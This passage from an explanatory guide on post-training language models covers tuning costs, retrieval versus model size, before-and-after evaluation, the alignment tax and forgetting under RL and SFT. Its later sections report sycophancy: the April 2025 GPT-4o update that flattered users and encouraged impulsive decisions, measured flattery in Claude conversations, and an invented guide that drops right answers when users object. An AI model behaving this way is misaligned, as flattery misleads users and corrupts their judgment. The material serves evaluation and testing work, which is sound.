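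Sturb and LawrenceC doubt the statistics behind the Densing Law and note that it was never meant to cover factual recall. The exact doubling time is therefore uncertain, but the contrast between the two kinds of test is large enough to act on. Within a year, a team can expect a newer model of the same size as its current small one to reason better, but the newer model will probably lack about as many facts.

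### What tuning costs now

The 2022 advice assumed that tuning took less than 2% as much computation as pretraining. By Lambert's figures, the share had reached about 5% for DeepSeek-R1, and some developers have since raised it much further. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, builds its Composer models on other companies' open models. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning for Composer 1.5 took more computation than pretraining its base model. For Composer 2.5, it repeats an estimate that Cursor's own training accounted for about 85% of the total computation. That share may include more than reinforcement learning, because Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* also describes continued pretraining.

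Counting operations understates the cost of reinforcement learning, which uses hardware inefficiently because it spends much of its time generating answers. Epoch AI, a research group, assumes that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining and 5–20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of those ranges, an operation takes twice as long in reinforcement learning. This would raise the cost of InstructGPT's tuning from 1.8% to 3.4% of the cost of pretraining.

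Developers spend most of these large budgets on skills such as programming, which they train with checkable rewards. Preference tuning for tone, format or obedience is still cheap. The 2022 advice still holds for behaviour, but post-training as a whole no longer "costs almost nothing".

It is also unclear how far post-training can substitute for a better base model. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* says that OpenAI used one base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so that 18 months of gains came from post-training alone. On Li's questions, GPT-4o scored 65.4% and GPT-5 scored 75.8%, a gain that would normally require a model four to five times larger. If SemiAnalysis is right, better recall may explain the gain. But Li's comparison of different models' wrong answers suggests that several models in the GPT-5 series came from separate training runs, and OpenAI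 has not published enough to settle this.

Cursor's experience, by contrast, supports using a larger model as well as tuning behaviour. Rush says in *A technical report on Composer 2* that the better a model had learned to predict text before reinforcement learning, the better it did afterwards. Cursor, which had put most of its computation into post-training, is now training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times as much total computation.

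In 2022, InstructGPT was compared with GPT-3, which had no tuning, whereas almost any large model on sale today has had a great deal. A small tuned model now competes with large models that already follow instructions, so its advantage will probably be smaller than InstructGPT's.

### A drafting assistant

Suppose a company uses a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters to turn its staff's notes into letters, and the letters are often too long or in the wrong tone. The staff collect 100 bad letters and find that in 90 cases the notes contained every fact the letter needed, so the problem is mostly the model's behaviour.

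The company can tune the 8B model or switch to one with 80 billion parameters. In this example, the 8B model costs $0.20 per million tokens, the larger model costs $2, and each letter uses 2,000 tokens. Tuning requires 5,000 human comparisons at $4 each, plus $5,000 for computing and checks, for a total of $25,000.

| Letters per month | 8B model | 80B model | Months for tuning to pay for itself |
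|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $400 | $4,000 | 7 |
| 100,000 | $40 | $400 | 69 |

If both options write equally good letters, the choice depends on how many letters the company needs. Training costs per user fall as a product grows, but running costs per user don't (Epoch AI, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*). At a million letters a month, tuning the small model is the better purchase. At 100,000 a month, the company should take the larger model, because a better small model will probably be on sale long before the tuning has paid for itself.

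The company can check whether the letters would be equally good by running the 100 failed cases through the 80B model, which costs about 40 cents. If that model makes the same mistakes, a larger model won't fix them, and the company should tune at either volume if the letters matter enough. An AI judge could reduce the cost of the comparisons if people check a sample of its choices.

### A closed-book guide to obscure facts

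Now suppose a publisher wants a travel guide that answers questions about small museums, old bridges and minor towns from its parameters alone. If the questions are about as obscure as Li's, the line gives these predictions:

| Parameters | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8 billion | 39% |
| 80 billion | 54% |
| 800 billion | 70% |
| 14 trillion | 90% |

Preference tuning would make the guide more pleasant to read without adding many facts. Training it to express uncertainty is worthwhile, because an 8B guide would otherwise give a wrong answer to many of the 61% of questions it can't answer correctly. Recall training might help with facts the model has stored, but it did little for Yang and colleagues' models on questions as hard as SimpleQA's.

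The larger model is the better choice for this product, but still not a very good one, because a guide that is right 90% of the time would need almost nine times as many parameters as the largest open model in Li's sample. That estimate has a threefold error band, so the guide could need anywhere from 4 to 44 trillion parameters.

If the guide must work without documents, the publisher should look for the way of storing facts that takes the least memory. Allen-Zhu and Li found that reducing each parameter to 8 bits lost no facts, but that reducing it to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. In eight gigabytes of memory, a model with 8 billion parameters at 8 bits would therefore hold more knowledge (16 billion bits) than one with 16 billion parameters at 4 bits (11 billion bits). Allen-Zhu and Li tested only one compression method, on models filled close to capacity,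 so newer methods may do better.

A mixture-of-experts model saves computation instead of memory. In the same study, models with 32 experts used 8.8% of their parameters for each token and stored only 1.3 times less factual knowledge than ordinary models of the same total size. Such a model suits a guide that runs on a server better than one that runs on a phone, where memory is usually the tighter limit.

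### A small tuned model with retrieval

The publisher could also drop the closed-book requirement and let the model look facts up, since memorising many facts takes a large model. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained small models on tables of facts and found that the number of facts a model could memorise rose in proportion to its size. Extrapolating from this, they estimate that memorising all 15 billion facts in Wikidata would take a model with about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data. This is a large extrapolation, since their largest model had half a billion parameters. But the estimate amounts to 67 parameters per fact, which is plausible if each parameter stores about 1 bit after 100 exposures. At 100 bytes per fact, a database of the same facts would need 1.5 terabytes, which fits on a single disk.

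Unlike a database, the models also stored facts inefficiently and tended to overwrite earlier facts with later ones. Learning who runs a company did not make it easier to learn which company that person runs, so the two directions took up about as much room as two unrelated facts.

The next table compares the options for the guide, assuming that the price per token rises in proportion to model size, that a question and its answer take 200 tokens, and that retrieval adds 2,000 tokens of documents and finds the right passage 95% of the time. The accuracies with the right passage come from Lin and colleagues, who measured 66% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 91% for one with 70 billion on hard Wikipedia questions.

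| Option | Expected accuracy | Cost per million questions |
|---|---|---|
| 8B alone | 39% | $40 |
| 80B alone | 54% | $400 |
| 800B alone | 70% | $4,000 |
| 8B with retrieval | 63% | $440 |
| 80B with retrieval | 86% | $4,400 |

Retrieval makes prompts longer, which makes it about as expensive as a model ten times larger, but it still gives more right answers for the money at both price levels. The accuracy figures come from two different tests, so the gaps are approximate. The 8B model with retrieval would fall behind the 80B model alone if the search found the right passage less than about 82% of the time.

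A model that uses retrieval needs to read carefully instead of recalling stored facts, and tuning can improve that skill. Wei and colleagues' three-way reward did so for Llama-3.1-8B when the model had documents to consult. Newer small models should also read better than the 2024 models in the table, but they probably don't know many more facts.

A large model without documents still makes sense when users may ask about almost anything and no document collection covers it, or when an answer depends on connecting many scattered facts that a search would miss. The travel guide doesn't need one, even if it has to work offline, because a million facts about museums and bridges would take up about 100 megabytes, a small fraction of the space the 8B model needs.

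## Checking what the training gained and lost

A travel-guide model can win more comparisons after training without getting more facts right. To find out what changed, the publisher should test the versions from just before and just after training with the same questions and settings.

### Five tests, run before and after

1. Blind preference ratings. People compare the two models' answers in random order, without knowing which model wrote which. Some of them should be people who supplied none of the training comparisons.
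2. Instruction-following checks. A program tests whether each answer obeys a rule, such as a word limit or a required language.
3. Closed-book questions, sorted by rarity. Zhang and colleagues' counts of how often subject and answer appear together are one way to sort them.
4. Pass@k on the same questions. The prompt should tell both models to guess when unsure, or a model that has learned to admit doubt will seem to have lost facts.
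5. Abstention. Right, wrong and declined answers each need their own count.

InstructGPT's results on TruthfulQA show why the last count matters. Ouyang and colleagues tested a version trained without the extra pretraining text, and 75.5% of its answers were true. When they told it to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, that share rose to 94.4%, but the share of answers that were both true and informative fell from 75.2% to 58.8%.

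An average can also hide losses, because a model that forgets ten facts and learns ten others gets the same score. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the model before and after post-training question by question, counting the answers that went from right to wrong and those that went from wrong to right.

On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes are luck. If a model guesses evenly among $k$ options whenever it doesn't know the answer, the share of questions that should go from right to wrong by chance is

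$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}})$$

where $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$ are the accuracies before and after training. The fraction is the share of lucky right answers before, and the bracket is the share of wrong answers after. With four options and an accuracy of 70% both times, chance alone should turn 3% of the answers from right to wrong. Questions without options largely avoid this problem.

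The combination of scores shows what kind of change took place:

| What improved | Preferences and instruction following | Default closed-book answers | Right at least once in 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Up | Flat | Flat |
| Recall | Flat or up | Up, mostly on moderately rare facts | Flat |
| Knowledge | Flat or up | Up, on facts in the training data | Up, on the same facts |

The last row needs a control group. Yang and colleagues found that recall training led the model to give some correct answers that had never appeared in 128 samples, although the training had not supplied those facts. A developer who wants to claim that training taught a model new facts should also test equally rare facts that the training data left out, and should word the questions differently from the training data.

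### An invented example

Suppose the publisher trains its 8B guide on travellers' comparisons, with an added reward for correct factual answers and a penalty for wrong ones. The scores below are invented. Each group of places has 400 questions.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Blind comparisons won | 36% | 64% |
| Comparisons won when the answers are of similar length | 43% | 57% |
| Instructions followed | 61% | 78% |
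| Well-known places: right by default | 82% | 83% |
| Lesser-known places: right by default | 41% | 47% |
| Lesser-known places: right at least once in 128 samples | 70% | 69% |
| Obscure places: right by default | 8% | 7% |
| Obscure places: wrong by default | 85% | 58% |
| Obscure places: declined to answer | 7% | 35% |
| Obscure places: right at least once in 128 samples | 21% | 20% |
| Right answers dropped when the user objects | 14% | 29% |

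The guide's conduct improved. It follows instructions more often and gives far fewer wrong answers about obscure places, though its share of right answers there fell by one percentage point. The gain in preferences is smaller than it looks, because half of the 14-point lead in its 64% win rate over an even split disappears when the answers are of similar length.

Recall improved on lesser-known places. Suppose 44 of the 400 answers went from wrong to right and 20 went from right to wrong. If the changes were random, the two counts would be about equal. The gap of 24 is three times the standard error, $\sqrt{64}=8$, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The share of questions answered correctly at least once did not rise, so the guide probably already contained these facts.

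Nothing in the table suggests that the guide gained new knowledge. It now gives up a right answer twice as often when a user objects, a fault that shows only in the last row.

### The alignment tax

Training a model's behaviour can make it worse at other tasks. This loss is called the alignment tax, and Ouyang and colleagues found it on four public tests. SQuAD and DROP contain questions about a passage in the prompt, and DROP's questions often require counting or arithmetic. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a text, and in the fourth test it translates French into English. The table gives the 175B models' scores when the prompt included worked examples.

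| Test | GPT-3 | After SFT | After RLHF | After RLHF with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| Translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The losses on SQuAD and DROP are poor evidence that RLHF erased facts, because both tests supply the passage that contains the answer. Part of the loss may come from style, since the tests score an answer by the words it shares with a short reference, and a model that replies in full sentences loses points.

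Mixing in pretraining text reversed most of the performance drops caused by RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy on the 1.3B model, which was to strengthen the KL penalty. Even with a coefficient of 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, performance on SQuAD and DROP didn't fully recover, and the model's reward scores were much lower. Results were similar whether the penalty kept the policy close to the SFT model or to GPT-3.

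A likely reason is that the two terms act on different text. The KL penalty applies only to the model's answers to customers' prompts, so it resists the changes the training is meant to make and protects other tasks only indirectly. The pretraining term applies to passages on every subject and leaves the model freer to change how it answers customers.

The pretraining mix had costs and limits of its own:

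- Without worked examples in the prompt, DROP fell from 27.5 for GPT-3 to 13.1 after RLHF, and mixing in pretraining text raised it only to 15.2. SFT had already lowered it to 15.8.
- The share of true and informative answers on TruthfulQA was 68.9% with the mix and 75.2% without it, possibly because web text repeats the misconceptions that the test looks for.
- The mix doubled the training time.
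- The benefit faded in longer runs. When the researchers trained the 1.3B model for twice as long, its SQuAD and DROP scores went from above GPT-3's to slightly below.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) found in *RL's Razor* that closeness to the starting model matters a great deal, even though the KL penalty performed poorly. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct without a KL penalty on maths, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, using either SFT or GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward. For each method they trained dozens of models with different settings, then compared models that had learned the new task equally well. They measured forgetting with six benchmarks of other abilities, including HellaSwag and a general knowledge test.

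As the model improved at the new task, its scores on those benchmarks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT, most steeply after training on maths. The trade-off caused by SFT on the chemistry questions was similar at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far each method moves the model's answers. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, in ten wordings that each have a probability of 5%. Reinforcement learning accepts any right answer, so it can double the probability of all ten. The KL divergence of the new policy from the old one is then

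$$\log\frac{1}{0.5}\approx0.69$$

If an SFT dataset contains only one of the wordings, training pushes that wording from 5% towards 100%, and the divergence approaches $\log(1/0.05)\approx3.0$. Both models always answer correctly, but the SFT model has moved much further from the starting model.

To test this, the researchers trained a small image classifier to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so the classifier could be correct in many ways. The divergence on this new task accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the classifier forgot of an older task. The classifier forgot even less with SFT than with reinforcement learning when the researchers chose the correct labels closest to its existing outputs. The choice of training answers therefore mattered more than the algorithm.

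In the language models, divergence accounted for 71% of the variation. An experiment on the chemistry questions showed that the advantage came from training on fresh answers from the current model, not from penalising wrong ones. Reinforcement learning also changed the internal representations of Wikipedia paragraphs less than SFT did. On a scale where 1 means identical to the original model, similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT.

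These results are compatible with InstructGPT's. Staying close to the starting model on the training prompts reduces forgetting but doesn't guarantee that the model will keep every other ability. Also, Shenfeld and colleagues rewarded correctness, whereas a reward model that favours a particular style could move a policy further from the starting model.

Harmon and colleagues found a smaller difference in practice. They compared almost 30 pairs of models from before and after a stage of training, and saw similar forgetting whether developers had trained for reasoning with SFT or with reinforcement learning. After correcting for chance, they found that instruction tuning typically turned fewer than 20% of answers from right to wrong, with the worst losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. They caution that a lost answer may be a failure of recall, and that many of the gains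 are also improvements in recall.

*RL's Razor* is better evidence about the methods than the released models are, because it held the task and prompts constant. The released models differ in their data as well as their training, which makes them a better guide to what a buyer will encounter. They also give a team that can only run SFT another reason to use rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model on its own correct answers.

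### Better on unfamiliar tasks, but less varied

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared SFT and RLHF versions of a 7B LLaMA model. One pair learned to summarise Reddit posts and another to follow instructions, and GPT-4 judged the answers. RLHF did better than SFT on both familiar tasks and unfamiliar ones, such as summarising news articles. Its performance also dropped less than SFT's on unfamiliar tasks, most clearly on the hardest test, where each instruction contained several steps. On easier tests, performance dropped by about the same amount with both methods.

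They then sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's. Its summaries of different posts were also somewhat more alike, so the model had drifted towards a single style.

The formula for the best policy suggests why. Suppose a model has five equally likely openings for a frog story, and one scores 0.1 higher than the others. With InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, that opening becomes $e^{5}\approx148$ times as likely as each of the others, which gives it a probability of 97%. When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the KL penalty, however, the summaries became worse and also less varied, although the formula implies that a stronger penalty should preserve variety. They did not establish the cause.

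SFT can reduce variety too. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports that an OpenAI model trained with SFT was more prone to overconfident, repetitive output than a later one trained with RLHF. The two models may have differed in other ways, so the controlled comparison is stronger evidence, at least for short summaries. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety between the instruction-following models, but their measures were designed for shorter answers.

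Lost variety makes the before-and-after test harder to interpret. A model that gives one wrong answer 99.9% of the time will rarely produce the right one in 128 samples, even if its parameters still hold it. When pass@k falls, it is worth asking the model for related facts before concluding that it has forgotten anything. A team that needs many different stories or ideas should also measure variety directly, or keep the SFT model for that job.

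### What a preference score rewards

Human raters and AI judges tend to reward length, a confident tone and agreement with the user, especially when they can't check the facts. A model can therefore earn a higher preference score without becoming more accurate.

Comparing answers of similar length reduces the first effect. For the other two, the judge needs a way to check correctness. Blind rating doesn't help, because the flattery is still in the answer when the model's name is hidden.

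### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

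OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account of how the update came about. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked useful alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

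Some invented numbers show how an extra reward can tip the balance:

| Answer | Main reward | Thumbs reward | Total with thumbs at half weight | Total with thumbs at full weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Flattery | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

At half weight the honest answer wins, and at full weight flattery does, although neither answer has changed.

The results of OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good. Its standard evaluations covered maths, coding, chat and personality, and a trial with a small share of users suggested people liked the new model. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI put more weight on the positive results and released the model.

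The user trial was a weak safeguard because it relied on much the same signal as the new reward. If people click thumbs-up on flattery during training, they will probably do so in a trial too. OpenAI could have used its existing Model Spec, a written description of how its models should behave, as an independent check. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the Spec has a whole section against sycophancy.

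OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, then restored the previous version. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behavioural problems block a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, try some updates on volunteers first, and publish known limitations with each update.

### Flattery in current models

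Language models have continued to flatter users since that update. In May 2026, the software developer Simon Willison quoted an Anthropic study of how people ask Claude for personal guidance. The study found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, with a lower rate elsewhere.

Such conversations seldom have a right answer to check against. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines social sycophancy as protecting a user's self-image too much, and introduces a benchmark to measure it. The Decoder describes an example from a related study in *Science*. A user confessed to feelings for a junior colleague. A human reply called the behaviour predatory, while Claude praised the user for taking an honourable path. Participants who trusted a reply less because they knew it came from an AI were just as easily swayed. Telling raters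 to watch for flattery may therefore not be enough to keep it out of preference data.

A developer can test for sycophancy with pairs of prompts that differ in one detail. For example, the developer can ask the model to judge the same essay once as the user's work and once as a stranger's, or describe the same quarrel from each side. Another test is to ask a factual question and then object to the model's answer without giving an argument. No single test is enough, because the results depend heavily on the kind of sycophancy being tested. Gemini was the most sycophantic model on a benchmark of factual objections but the least on *ELEPHANT*.
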